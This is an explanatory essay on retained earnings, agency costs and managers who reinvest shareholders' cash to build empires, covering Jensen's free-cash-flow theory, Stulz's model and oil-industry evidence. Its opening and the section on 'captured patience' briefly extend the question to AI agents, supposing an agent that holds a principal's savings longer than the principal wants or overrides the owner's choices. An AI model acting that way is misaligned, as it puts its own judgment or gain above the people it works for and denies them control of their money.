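# Retained earnings, managerial empire-building and AI agents that reinvest for their owners

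## When does keeping an owner's money invested serve the owner?

A company can pay its profit to its shareholders or keep it as retained earnings. The shareholders own the company, but the board of directors they elect and the senior managers the board appoints decide how much to pay out. Economists call the shareholders principals and the managers their agents, because the managers are supposed to put the shareholders' interests first. For forty years, finance researchers have tested whether managers keep too much because they gain from running a bigger company. The same question comes up whenever one party invests another's money, and it now applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a person's behalf, such as moving or investing money.

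A company can send a dollar of after-tax profit to shareholders as a dividend or use it to buy back some of their shares. Economists call both of these payout. The company can instead keep the dollar to buy a machine, fund research, repay a loan, acquire a competitor or leave in the bank. Its accounts record no cost for keeping the dollar, but the shareholders lose whatever they would have earned with it.

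That forgone return, which is what shareholders could earn elsewhere at the same risk, is the cost of capital. A project's net present value is what its future cash is worth today minus what the project costs. Dividing future cash by one plus the cost of capital, once for each year until the cash arrives, gives its value today. At 9%, $109 a year from now is worth $100 today, so a project that costs $100 and returns $109 next year has a net present value of zero, and shareholders should not care whether the company takes it. Keeping a dollar therefore serves shareholders only if the dollar earns at least the cost of capital.

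Suppose a company keeps $100 for 30 years and earns 6% a year on it, while its owners could have earned 9%.

| Years kept | In the company at 6% | In the owners' hands at 9% | Today's worth of the company's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $179 | $237 | $76 |
| 20 | $321 | $560 | $57 |
| 30 | $574 | $1,327 | $43 |

The $100 grows to about $574, but the owners are still worse off by more than half of what they started with. The accounts don't show this loss because accounting profit deducts the interest a company pays its lenders but not the return its shareholders gave up. The investment brings in $6 in its first year and about $33 in its thirtieth, so profit rises every year. The company doesn't go bust either. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz, 2025), a survey of the work of the economist most closely associated with this subject, describes companies with a "cash cow", a set of assets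 that generates a lot of cash, whose managers can waste the money with little risk of failure.

The test applies to the next dollar the company keeps, and a company that earns 20% on its old business may be able to earn no more than 6% on that dollar. The comparison also has to be at the same risk. If government bonds pay 4%, an equally safe project that returns 6% is a good one. Analysts have to estimate the cost of capital, and over long periods the result depends heavily on their estimate. If they put the owners' alternative at 7% instead of 9%, the same thirty years leave $75 of value rather than $43.

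*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project with a positive net present value. In company accounts, the term means operating cash flow minus capital spending, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. If a company has $500 million of operating cash flow and spends $300 million on new plant, of which only $180 million goes into worthwhile projects, its accounts show free cash flow of $200 million. By Jensen's definition it had $320 million, and its managers spent $120 million of that on projects that lose value. The more they waste on plant, the smaller the accounting figure gets. Jensen's figure is the one that matters to shareholders, but outsiders cannot observe it because they would need to know the prospects of every project the company might have taken, which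 is a large part of why the research has been hard to settle.

### Selling shares instead

A shareholder who wants cash can sell some shares instead of waiting for a dividend. Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani used this point in 1961 to argue that if a company's investments are fixed, its dividend policy makes no difference to its shareholders' wealth. Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* compares this to a pizza, whose size does not depend on how many slices you cut.

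Suppose a company has a business worth $900, $100 in cash and 100 shares outstanding, so each share is worth $10. One owner holds ten shares. If the company pays out the cash, she receives $10 and keeps shares worth $90. If the company instead invests the cash at 9%, her shares stay at $100, and she can get the same result by selling one for $10 and keeping nine worth $90.

Now suppose the managers announce that they will invest the cash at 6% for thirty years. The $100 is worth $43 to any buyer who could earn 9% elsewhere, so the company is worth $943 and each share $9.43. She sells one share for $9.43, and her other nine are worth about $85. She has lost her tenth of the $57 fall in the company's value, and selling did not save any of it. The buyer paid the lower price and so earns a fair 9%. If investors had not foreseen the bad investment, she would have avoided the loss on the share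 she sold, and the buyer would have taken it instead.

A market in shares lets shareholders with different levels of patience own the same company. One who wants to spend now and one who is saving for grandchildren can both be content with a company that reinvests every dollar at 9%, since the first can sell shares and the second can hold them. But selling doesn't let shareholders avoid the loss from returns below the cost of capital, because the share price already reflects those returns.

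In *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem* (2005), DeAngelo and DeAngelo made this point against the 1961 argument. They argued that once a company can hold cash back, payout policy matters in the same way investment policy does. Managers could take every project with a positive net present value and still deny shareholders full value by keeping the remaining cash indefinitely, so shareholders need a rule for payout as well as for investment.

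Selling also works less well without a deep market. *Dividend irrelevance and firm control* (2014) gives the example of a co-founder who raises cash by selling part of her stake. The sale can lower the firm's value, because money may then go to perquisites instead of investment, and she avoids that loss only if she can trust the buyer completely.

### Ownership without control

None of this would matter much if owners made the decisions themselves. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means gave the classic account of why they do not. They argued that a person who buys shares in a large corporation surrenders his wealth to the people who control it, and may end up receiving only "the wages of capital".

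The numbers came from an earlier article, *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931), which sorted the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929 by who held ultimate control. Managers held control at 44% of the companies, which had 58% of the group's wealth. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder had about a third of one per cent of the stock, the top twenty together had 2.7%, and no director or officer was among the twenty. A small shareholder in such a company could skip the election or sign a proxy giving his vote to a committee the managers had picked, so the managers could in effect choose their own successors. Means acknowledged that many of his classifications were careful guesses. Later historians have disputed the picture, but *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, a survey of their work, concludes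 that separation remains the right reference point for large American companies even if the pattern varies.

In the chapter *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, Berle and Means wrote that a shareholder wants the most profit compatible with reasonable risk, as large a share of it paid out as the good of the business allows, and stock he can sell freely at a fair price. They then showed how a controlling group's interests might differ. If a group with 60% of the stock makes $1 million by selling the company overpriced property, it bears $600,000 of the company's loss and is still $400,000 ahead, and it would gain more with a smaller stake. They discussed reinvestment in one sentence, writing that if those in control reinvested profits to enlarge their own power, their interests might run directly against the owners'. They treated other motives as tempting speculation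 and did not pursue them.

Their summary of the law helps explain why reinvestment is the harder case. Managers owed the company a decent amount of attention, fidelity to its interests, and reasonable business prudence. A director who secretly sells the company his own land at an inflated price has broken the duty of fidelity, and a court can undo the sale. A manager who builds a sound plant that earns 6% has paid attention, pocketed nothing and reported a profit, so it is hard to see what a shareholder would sue over.

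Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gave economists a general vocabulary for such losses. It defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more people (the principals) engage another (the agent) to perform a service and let the agent make some of the decisions. If both sides look after themselves, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Agency costs are the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good behaviour (bonding), and the "residual loss", which is the value still lost because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for the principal. In the thirty-year example, the whole $57 is residual loss if there is no monitoring or bonding.

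Their analysis starts from a manager who owns the entire company. When he spends a dollar of its money on a grander office, he bears the full cost. Once he has sold 5% of the shares, each dollar spent on the office costs him only 95 cents, so he spends a little more on it. Investors expect this. Say the company is worth $100 million with him as sole owner, and a buyer of half the shares expects it to be worth $90 million after the sale. She will pay $45 million, not $50 million. His remaining half is also worth $45 million, so he bears the entire $10 million loss. That gives him a reason to agree to audits and restrictions before he sells. This gives less protection to people who already hold shares when managers start to behave worse than anyone expected.

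Agency costs therefore don't prove that owners would do better without agents. In *The Structure of Ownership and the Theory of the Firm*, Demsetz (1983) thought that the fears of Berle and Means made little sense given why owners choose the arrangements they do. Owner-managers indulge themselves too. In his later years, Henry Ford insisted on dominating everyone around him while his company declined, and he kept his job because he owned it. An absent owner gets no pleasure from a manager's indulgences, so he will demand a larger pay cut for tolerating them than he would have imposed on himself. This is a good argument about perks that owners can see, but Demsetz granted that it weakens when monitoring is costly. Retained earnings are about as costly to monitor as anything in business, since it may take a decade or two to learn what a retained dollar earned.

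### Whose patience is it?

An agent who holds on to money for a long time may be doing one of three different things, which can look identical from the outside.

An agent that keeps money invested may be doing what the owner wants. A 25-year-old who tells a fund manager to pay out nothing for forty years has no reason to complain when the manager follows that instruction. Retaining earnings likewise serves shareholders when their company has many good projects. Black suggested in *Dividend Puzzle* that a company that pays no dividend may be showing confidence in opportunities it would miss if it paid one. He also suggested that its shareholders can gain twice, because the shares may rise by more than the lost dividends and capital gains were taxed more lightly than dividends at the time.

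Or the agent may save more than the owner asks in order to correct the owner's impatience. Economists measure impatience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to a benefit a year from now relative to the same benefit today. Someone with a discount factor of 0.8 treats next year's dollar as worth 80 cents today, and may on reflection wish that he didn't. Means used a child who owns a business and a guardian who runs it to explain the separation of ownership and control. A guardian who won't let a sixteen-year-old spend an inheritance on a car is overriding the owner for the owner's sake, and some saving advice from AI systems might be justified in the same way. The guardian's conduct is acceptable because the child gets the money later, with the return on it, and will probably agree by then that the guardian was right.

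Finally, the agent may save more because it benefits from doing so, for example by running a bigger company or earning a fee that grows with the balance. "Captured patience" is this reference's own term for this, not a standard one in finance. It means an agent holding back a principal's resources for longer, or on worse terms, than the principal would choose, to the agent's own benefit. The definition includes both delay and worse terms because the main harm differs between principals. Shareholders in a listed company suffer mainly from worse terms, since they can sell if they dislike the wait. A child with a guardian, or a person whose savings sit with an agent that will not release them, has no share to sell, so a delay can hurt them even at a fair return.

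The agent's gain also separates captured patience from an honest mistake. A manager who sincerely expects a new plant to return 12% and gets 6% costs the owners as much as one who knew it would return 6% and built it anyway. Better forecasts might have stopped the first manager, but not the second.

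## Why would managers retain and reinvest more than shareholders want?

Managers take advantage of an owner's patience only if they gain from keeping the money. In Jensen's account, the best known, paying out cash reduces managers' power because it leaves them less to spend. It also makes them more likely to need outside money for their next project. When they seek it, bankers and analysts examine the company, its managers and the project, and investors judge them through the price they pay for the new shares or bonds. Managers who fund the project from retained profit avoid this scrutiny and the risk that outside money will be too expensive or unavailable.

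The point about questions came from Michael Rozeff and Frank Easterbrook, whom Jensen credits. Some companies pay dividends and sell new securities in the same year, though they could save the bankers' fees by keeping the profit. Easterbrook argued in 1984 that this is useful because it regularly puts managers in front of investors who will pay only what the company is worth.

Jensen then argued that managers gain from making the company larger than is best for shareholders. A larger company gives them more resources to control, and their pay tends to rise when sales grow. Growth also creates jobs to promote people into. A company with 100 senior posts, each held for about ten years, has ten vacancies a year. If it grows by 5%, it adds about five more posts, so about fifteen people are promoted that year instead of ten. Many companies reward middle managers with promotions instead of annual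 bonuses, so the pressure to expand can come from below even if the chief executive doesn't want to. Shrinking means cancelling projects on which people have built careers, and Jensen thought that such cuts often do not happen until a crisis forces them.

The extra pay a manager gets from running a larger company can outweigh his loss as a shareholder. Suppose a chief executive earns $4 million a year and owns 0.3% of a $5 billion company. He invests $500 million in projects worth only $350 million, so the shareholders lose $150 million and his own stake falls by $450,000. Baker, Jensen and Murphy reported in *Compensation and Incentives* (1988) that a company 10% larger than another pays its top executives about 3% more. If the projects make his company 10% larger and his pay follows that pattern, he earns another $120,000 a year. After five years, the extra pay exceeds his loss, even when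 discounted at 9% a year.

That sum may make the theory look stronger than it is. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Gabaix and Landier explained the link between pay and company size by assuming that larger companies compete for more able managers. If they are right, a manager cannot get the higher pay just by making his company larger. Kevin Murphy's evidence, which Jensen cited, is more relevant because it relates changes in pay to growth in sales.

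Managers may also care about which projects the company chooses. In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), Shleifer and Vishny described managers who pick investments that are worth more under their own control than under anyone else's. A chief executive known for running railways has a reason to buy more railways. Replacing him then costs shareholders more, so he can get higher pay, more perks and more say over strategy. He could do this without making the company too large, so a researcher looking only for excessive growth would miss it.

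### Where the cash outruns the projects

Jensen expected the problem to be most severe in companies that earn economic rents, which are returns above what the same resources could earn elsewhere. In a competitive market, a company that wastes money has higher costs than its rivals and may not survive, but a company earning rents is under less pressure. A broadcaster earns rents when regulators limit the number of licences, and an oil company earns them on a field it bought before the price of oil rose. These businesses also produce a lot of free cash flow, so spare money tends to be found where competition does least to limit waste.

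A company with plenty of good projects uses up its own cash and has to return to investors repeatedly, which gives them regular chances to judge its managers. But a company with large cash flows and poor prospects can go for years without raising outside money.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flow of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the top 200 companies in a business magazine's survey. Profits were high because oil already in the ground had become more valuable, but the return on new wells was falling. Consumption had dropped, interest rates and drilling costs had risen, and people no longer expected prices to keep climbing. Jensen concluded that the industry had to shrink, though an executive who judged new wells by the company's average return would have seen a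 reason to expand.

Jensen's other candidates included tobacco, where demand was falling but sales still generated a lot of cash, and broadcasting, where regulators also capped the number of licences one owner could hold, so a successful owner had few ways to expand in its own business. Stulz notes that Jensen returned to declining markets in his 1993 presidential address to the American Finance Association, arguing that companies in them are especially vulnerable.

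The oil case also shows why buyers of shares can't always protect themselves by paying less, as the buyer in Jensen and Meckling's example did. Few people who bought oil shares in 1970 can have expected the price of crude to rise tenfold, so they had little reason to demand a discount for what managers might do with the proceeds. The price rise made many of them richer anyway, which may have made the waste easier to overlook.

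### Growth as a goal before 1986

Economists had described growth-seeking managers long before Jensen. William Baumol, in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959), proposed that managers of large companies maximise sales revenue, as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders. Take a company that makes a product for $20 a unit and can sell 40 units at $60 or 45 units at $55. Selling 40 brings in $2,400 of revenue and the highest possible profit, $1,600. If shareholders will accept a profit of $1,575, Baumol's manager sells 45, because that raises revenue to $2,475.

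In Robin Marris's *The Economic Theory of 'Managerial' Capitalism* (1964), managers want the company to grow quickly for many years, and retained earnings pay for much of the growth. For example, a company that earns 12% on $100 of capital and retains half its earnings grows by 6% a year. Its shareholders receive $6 in the first year and 6% more each year after that, which is worth $200 to them if their cost of capital is 9%.

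Now suppose the managers keep three quarters of the profit. The company would grow by 9% a year if it still earned 12%, but to grow that fast it has to enter less promising markets and spend more to win customers. If its return falls to 10%, it grows by 7.5% a year and pays a first dividend of $2.50, and the shares are worth about $167. After twenty years the company has $425 of capital instead of $321. The shareholders have lost a sixth of the value of their shares, even though the company still earns more than its cost of capital on average.

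Marris thought the threat of takeover limited how fast managers would grow a company. He tracked the ratio of the company's market value to the book value of its assets, which falls from 2.0 to about 1.67 in this example. The lower the ratio, the more tempting it is for an outsider to buy the company and run it differently. Managers who care about their jobs therefore grow the company faster than shareholders would like, but not so fast that they start to fear a bid.

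Baumol and Marris assumed that managers at any firm like growth. Jensen added an explanation of when that preference does the most damage, which later researchers could test.

He also had some evidence about what managers say they are trying to do. The first footnote of his article cites Gordon Donaldson's *Managing Corporate Wealth* (1984), a study of 12 large Fortune 500 companies. Donaldson concluded that their managers were maximising "corporate wealth" rather than the value of the company. By this he meant the purchasing power that management can use for its strategic purposes, including cash and unused credit. When a company with no good projects pays out $100 of cash, its shareholders are no poorer, since they hold the $100 themselves, but corporate wealth falls by $100. A manager trying to maximise corporate wealth will therefore see every dividend as a loss. Twelve companies is a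 small sample, and a study of managers' goals can't show how much money those goals cost anyone.

### A manager who invests every dollar

René Stulz's *Managerial Discretion and Optimal Financing Policies* (1990) shows why leaving managers with as little cash as possible can hurt shareholders, even if managers waste spare cash. In Stulz's model, managers enjoy investing and always invest all the cash they have. Each shareholder owns too little to watch them closely, and shareholders see neither the company's cash flow nor what managers do with it.

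Suppose a company will have cash of either 150 or 50, with equal odds. Each dollar of the first 100 it invests returns 1.20 in today's money, and each dollar beyond that returns 0.70. It cannot raise outside money. The loss is the shortfall in value compared with a company that always invests exactly 100. Shareholders can either leave the managers alone or make them commit to paying out 50 in either case.

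| | Cash of 150 | Cash of 50 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Invests 150 and loses 15 on the last 50 | Invests 50 and misses a gain of 10 | 12.5 |
| Commitment to pay out 50 | Invests 100 and loses nothing | Invests nothing and misses a gain of 20 | 10 |

The commitment saves 15 when the company is rich and costs another 10 when it is poor. It is worth having if the chance of the rich state is above 40%, because 15 times that chance then exceeds 10 times the chance of the poor state. At equal odds the shareholders should insist on it, even though half the time the company will have no money for projects that return 20%.

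In Stulz's model, outside investors won't lend to a company that is short of cash, because managers who want to invest as much as possible will always say they are short. Managers holding 150 would ask for another 50, just as managers holding 50 would. If investors met every request, the poor company would invest the right amount, but the rich one would invest 200 and lose 30, for an expected loss of 15, which is worse than lending to nobody. So the managers' taste for investment wastes money when the company has plenty and stops investors from believing them when it is short.

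The 40% threshold depends on the quality of the projects. It equals the gain on a good dollar divided by the sum of that gain and the loss on a bad dollar, here 0.20 divided by 0.50. If the good projects returned 1.60 instead of 1.20, the threshold would rise to two thirds, because taking a dollar from the poor company would lose a gain of 0.60 instead of 0.20. A shareholder in a young company with excellent prospects may therefore prefer to leave money with managers she knows will waste some of it. In an old company whose best projects return 1.05, the commitment is worthwhile once the chance of the rich state exceeds one in seven.

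Even the better arrangement loses 10, because no promise made in advance can suit both states. Stulz's managers are also simpler than real ones. They never hesitate over a bad project, and they never build a reputation for honesty that would let them raise money when they need it. A company whose investors trust its managers would do better than the table suggests. The section on what has made managers return cash covers the forms an advance promise can take, of which debt is the most important.

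### Sincere mistakes

Managers can overinvest without being selfish. Richard Roll suggested in 1986 that hubris might explain why companies overpay for acquisitions. J. B. Heaton's *Managerial Optimism and Corporate Finance* (2002) showed that managers who are loyal to their shareholders but too optimistic about their own company would also misuse free cash flow.

Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, define overconfidence as overestimating the value one can create. An overconfident chief executive thinks the stock market undervalues the company as it stands and expects too much of the projects he might choose. Malmendier and Tate show that he may invest too much or too little, depending on where the money comes from.

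Suppose a company has 10 million shares trading at a fair price of $100, but its chief executive believes they are worth $125. He has a project that costs $100 million and is worth $95 million, but he thinks it is worth $110 million. If the company has the cash, he goes ahead and the shareholders lose $5 million. If he has to sell a million new shares at $100 to pay for it, he drops the project, because he believes he would be giving the buyers $125 million of value for $100 million. By the same reasoning, he would turn down a good project that costs $100 million and is worth $108 million. Even if he valued it at $120 million, the $20 million gain he expected would be less than the $25 million he thinks he would be giving away.

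Malmendier and Tate predict from this that overconfident executives' investment depends more on their companies' cash than other executives' investment does, and that the difference is greatest in companies that would otherwise have to issue shares. A rational and loyal manager would make the same investments whether the money came from profit or from new shares. But Stulz's selfish manager also invests heavily when his company has plenty of cash and little when it doesn't, so we can't tell whether a manager is overconfident or selfish just from seeing investment rise and fall with cash flow.

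Managers' personal finances can show whether they overinvest to build an empire or because they are overconfident. Executives usually hold a great deal of their own company's stock, so they have good reason to cash in their options early and spread their risk. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Malmendier and Tate classified executives as overconfident if they repeatedly failed to do this. An empire-builder who knows that he is wasting shareholders' money has no reason to keep his own in the company. Giving him more shares would discourage the waste, because he would bear more of the loss. It wouldn't change the decisions of an overconfident manager, who already believes that he is making shareholders rich, although taking away spare cash would restrain both.

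Some companies may choose overconfident leaders on purpose. Malmendier and Tate cite a theoretical argument by Goel and Thakor that moderate overconfidence can raise a company's value by offsetting the caution of an executive with too much of his wealth at stake. A similar case is harder to make for a manager's desire to build an empire.

### The quiet life

The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." A manager who agrees with him won't build an empire. New factories and acquisitions mean longer hours, arguments with unions and a greater chance of public failure, so he may leave good projects alone. His company can still waste its free cash flow in Jensen's sense, since Jensen worried about inefficiency as well as bad projects. Costs rise because nobody wants to fight over them, or cash sits in the bank as protection against a difficult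 year.

*Empire-Builders and Shirkers* (Aggarwal and Samwick, 2003) models both empire-builders, who invest too much because they get private benefits from investing, and shirkers, who invest too little because investing is a private burden to them. A well-designed incentive contract should lead empire-builders to invest less and shirkers to invest more, improving the company's performance in both cases. The paper shows that researchers therefore can't tell which problem managers had just from finding that companies perform better when their managers have stronger incentives.

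The same manager can have reasons both to invest too little and to invest too much. *Agency Conflicts and Investment* (Elkamhi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) models managers who divert a slice of the company's net income to themselves and whose pay rises with the company's size. In the model, every new project requires new debt, and the interest payments reduce the income that managers divert from. Managers keep all of what they divert but own only part of the company, so they delay projects for longer than shareholders would like. Pay that rises with size gives them a reason to invest sooner. Elkamhi and colleagues fitted the model to data on American companies and concluded that the average company invests about 7.8% more than it would without these conflicts, and loses about 2.1% of its value because of them.

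Those numbers are modest, and they depend on a model that leaves out overconfident executives. Because every project in the model needs borrowed money, it also leaves out the situation that worried Jensen most, a company with more cash than it can use. The estimate is therefore better evidence about ordinary companies than about cash-rich ones.

### Rents and steady dividends

In Jensen's account, managers lose when the company pays out cash. Lambrecht and Myers (2010), in *A Lintner Model of Payout and Managerial Rents*, assume equally selfish managers but reach nearly the opposite view of payout. Their managers want rents, meaning real resources such as above-market salaries, job security, generous pensions and perks, which they share with a broad group of staff. The model explicitly leaves out the pleasure of running a big company.

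Shareholders in this model can throw the managers out, but doing so is costly, so they tolerate some rents as long as they get an adequate return. If intervening would recover 80% of the value of the equity, managers have to give shareholders 80 cents of every dollar the company distributes and can keep 20 cents. If earnings fall from 100 one year to 50 the next, shareholders' payout falls from 80 to 40 and managers' rents fall from 20 to 10.

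Managers who are used to taking 20 want to keep taking it. They can't do that by cutting the dividend, because shareholders would revolt. But if the company borrows 50 and distributes that as well, shareholders receive 80 again and managers take 20. Managers therefore have to keep the payout steady to keep their own income steady, and debt absorbs the ups and downs. In good years, managers hold back both their own rents and the payout and use the money to reduce debt.

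In 1956, John Lintner interviewed the managers of 28 large manufacturers and found that they moved dividends only part of the way towards a target each year. Suppose a company aims to pay out half its profit and closes 30% of the gap each year. If its profit rises from 100 to 140 and stays there, its dividend will rise from 50 to 56, then to about 60, on its way to 70. In Lambrecht and Myers's model, managers do this to smooth their own income. The steady dividend is a by-product, though a shareholder might take it as a sign that managers are looking after her.

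In Lambrecht and Myers's model, managers invest too little. Shareholders can spread their risks over many companies, but managers cannot sell their claim to future rents, so they avoid risky projects that shareholders would want. Lambrecht and Myers limit the model to mature, profitable companies that can borrow easily, and say it does not fit declining companies that should be selling assets. Several of Jensen's worst cases were in declining industries, so the model and Jensen's account could each be right about different companies.

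### Why size-seeking can pass for patience

The theories differ most clearly in what managers would do in two situations.

| What drives the manager | More cash than good projects | More good projects than cash |
|---|---|---|
| Size and control | Invests the surplus, knowing that it earns too little | Has to cut back, because investors do not believe him |
| Overconfidence | Invests the surplus, expecting a good return | Cuts back if he would have to sell shares, which he thinks are too cheap |
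| A quiet life | Lets cash or costs build up | Passes up some good projects even if he could fund them |
| Rents, in Lambrecht and Myers's model | Pays out most of it or reduces debt, and takes a share | Borrows to keep the payout steady, but avoids some risky projects |

None of these managers is unusually patient, but one who wants size and control can easily appear to be. He keeps dividends low, starts projects that will take decades to pay off, and talks about the long term. The founder of a company with excellent projects might do the same. But a manager who plans to retire in six years can start such projects without caring how they turn out, because he gets the power, the staff and the higher pay while they are being built and leaves before anyone finds out what they earn.

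A low return is harder to defend when owners are patient, because their loss grows the longer the company keeps the money, as in the earlier thirty-year example. An owner saving for her grandchildren should therefore object more strongly than one who will spend the money in ten years. A manager who answers complaints about low returns by appealing to the long term gives owners more reason to complain, unless he can show that returns will rise.

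A patient and loyal manager would pay out cash as soon as his next project looked likely to earn less than the cost of capital, because shareholders could invest the money elsewhere for just as long and expect to earn more. An empire-builder would keep the cash, but outsiders struggle to tell the two apart because the manager who wants to build the project usually knows best what it is likely to earn.

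## What have firms earned on the money they kept?

To find out whether managers waste retained earnings, researchers usually look at what many companies did with their cash and how their profits or share prices changed afterwards. The main difficulty is that companies with a lot of cash often have good projects too. Suppose a phone maker and a copper company each earn an extra $50 million and invest $40 million of it. The phone maker earned the money because its new handset sold out, so it has a good reason to build a second factory. The copper company earned it because a strike closed a rival's mine for a year, which doesn't make opening a new mine any more attractive. The two companies' accounts look the same, so finding that investment rises with cash flow doesn't show whether either company wasted anything.

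Even when the cash caused the investment, shareholders may have gained. A company may have had a good project that outsiders refused to fund because they couldn't judge it and feared overpaying for new shares. More cash would let it go ahead. *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) cites a 1988 study by Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, which found that investment followed cash flow more closely at companies that paid no dividends than at those that did. Growing companies that can't raise enough money would show that pattern even if they wasted none of it.

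A convincing test therefore needs cash that arrived for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, and some measure of what the extra investment was worth. Researchers who can't find such a case often use Tobin's q instead, which is essentially the ratio of market value to assets that Marris tracked. If a company's q is 0.5, another dollar spent in the same way will probably be worth less than a dollar. In *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis*, Lang, Stulz and Walkling (1991) used q to separate takeover bidders with good opportunities from those without.

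But q is a rough guide to whether a company has good projects. Gugler, Mueller and Yurtoglu point out in *Marginal q, Tobin's q, Cash Flow and Investment* that it roughly measures the average return on all of a company's capital, not the return on the next dollar it invests. A tobacco company with famous brands and nowhere good to expand can have a high q, so a researcher would count it among the companies with good projects, although it is the kind of company that worried Jensen.

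### Retained earnings compared with new money

In 1970, Baumol, Heim, Malkiel and Quandt tried to measure the return on retained earnings directly. They estimated how much large corporations' profits rose for each dollar invested in an earlier period, with separate estimates for reinvested cash, new debt and new shares. According to Mueller and Reardon's *Rates of return on corporate investment* (1993), the 1970 study found that reinvested cash earned between 3.0% and 4.6%, significantly less than money from new debt or new shares. Over the same period, shareholders could earn 13% to 18% on the stock market as a whole.

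Taken literally, the gap is far wider than the one between 6% and 9% in the earlier thirty-year example. Other economists soon challenged the result, and later papers supported both sides.

Researchers disagreed partly about how to measure returns. A plant may take four years to build, so a study that measures profits after three years will find no return, while one that measures them after six may find a good one. Accounting profits can also mislead. Suppose a company invests $100 million in a new product that adds $9 million to its annual profit, while competition cuts an older product's annual profit by $5 million. Total profit rises by $4 million, so the new investment appears to have earned 4% when it earned 9%.

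Mueller and Reardon tried to avoid both problems by looking at market value instead of profit. If investors expect a new plant to pay off in ten years, the share price should reflect that now. Suppose a company worth $1,000 million invests $150 million over a year and is worth $1,020 million at the end. If its existing assets lost 10% of their value over the year, the company would have been worth $900 million without the investment. The investment therefore added $120 million, or 80 cents per dollar invested. With a 9% cost of capital, this is equivalent to a permanent return of 7.2%.

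Mueller and Reardon applied the method to 699 large American companies from 1970 to 1988, and concluded that the returns were consistent with complaints about managers' investment decisions. These complaints included overinvesting in old technology, unprofitable mergers and poor judgment in general, so a low return wouldn't show that managers were building empires. The method also depends heavily on the assumption that assets lose 10% of their value. If the assets in the example had lost 13%, the investment would have added $150 million and earned exactly the cost of capital. Mueller and Reardon thought that 10% was about right for buildings, machines and research, too low for advertising and too high for the lasting advantages of a brand like Coca-Cola. The method also assumes that investors' mistakes about a company's value cancel out over time.

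The gap in returns between retained cash and new money may also reflect company age, since companies that sell new shares are often young and those that fund themselves from profits are often old. Mueller and Yun (1998), in *Rates of Return over the Firm's Lifecycle*, found that young American companies earned more than their cost of capital on new investment and mature ones earned less. Retained cash may therefore appear to earn less mainly because most of it belongs to mature companies, which is still what Jensen would expect.

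The gap may also depend on how easily managers can get money from outsiders. In *The Impact of Corporate Governance on Investment Returns*, Gugler, Mueller and Yurtoglu (2003) used differences in corporate governance, the rules and institutions that protect investors, to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Yurtoglu told a conference that managers who want to make low-return investments in a country with strong governance will prefer to use the company's own cash. In a country with weak governance, they can sell shares to pay for them, so the return on new shares may be poor as well. Finding no gap between the returns on the two sources is therefore weak evidence that managers spend money well.

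### Oil exploration after 1973

The oil industry illustrates the main difficulty, because a rise in the price of crude gives an oil company more cash and also makes looking for oil more worthwhile. A defender of the industry's spending can say that managers drilled more because drilling had become a better investment.

Jensen relied on share prices to answer this. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella studied spending announcements from 1975 to 1981 and found that oil companies' shares systematically fell when the companies announced higher spending on exploration and development, and rose when they announced cuts. Industrial companies' shares moved in the opposite direction. If higher oil prices had made more drilling worthwhile, investors should have welcomed the extra spending. They may have been wrong, but they reacted on the day of the news, without hindsight.

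Jensen also cited an analyst, B. Picchi, who calculated that 30 large oil companies earned, on average, less than 10% before tax on their exploration and development spending between 1982 and 1984. Estimates of what the industry's discoveries were worth ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. These estimates depend on expected oil prices, so they are less persuasive than the share-price reactions.

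Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought Marcor, a retailer, and Exxon bought Reliance Electric and the office equipment maker Vydec. Three other oil companies bought mining companies. Jensen ranked these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade, though he blamed the collapse of the minerals industry for part of the loss. He noted that the cash spent on acquisitions at least went to the acquired companies' shareholders. So overpaying for a mining company by $500 million does less harm to the economy than drilling $500 million worth of dry wells, but it is just as bad for the oil company's shareholders.

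*A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis* (Griffin, 1988) found a more moderate pattern in 25 petroleum companies from 1979 to 1985. Managers mostly based their exploration spending on its likely profitability, as textbooks recommend, but they also spent somewhat more when they had more cash. Griffin thought the effect of cash was too small to explain all the value shareholders gained when oil companies were restructured. *Alternative Models of Managerial Behavior* (Baltagi and Griffin, 1989) compared Jensen's explanation with the possibility that some managers were simply better than others. It examined spending on areas such as exploration, lease bids and research, and found considerable support for Jensen. On the whole, the evidence suggests that oil managers responded to profitability but also wasted a significant amount at the margin.

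### The other businesses that oil companies owned

When the price of oil fell in 1986, oil companies had less cash to spend on all their businesses, including those whose prospects had little to do with oil, such as department stores. In *Cash Flow and Investment*, Lamont (1997) looked only at these non-oil businesses, so that the fall in cash would be largely unrelated to how good their investment opportunities were. He found that the companies cut investment in them significantly compared with the median for each industry. The cuts fell mainly on units that the rest of the company had been subsidising in 1985.

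This is better evidence that cash affects investment than a simple comparison of rich and poor companies, but it is less clear that it shows waste. Perhaps oil money had been paying for bad projects in the subsidised units, and the fall in oil prices ended them. Or perhaps those units had good projects they couldn't fund from their own earnings, and the parent company could no longer afford to help. Lamont tested whether cash affects investment, and his result is consistent with both explanations.

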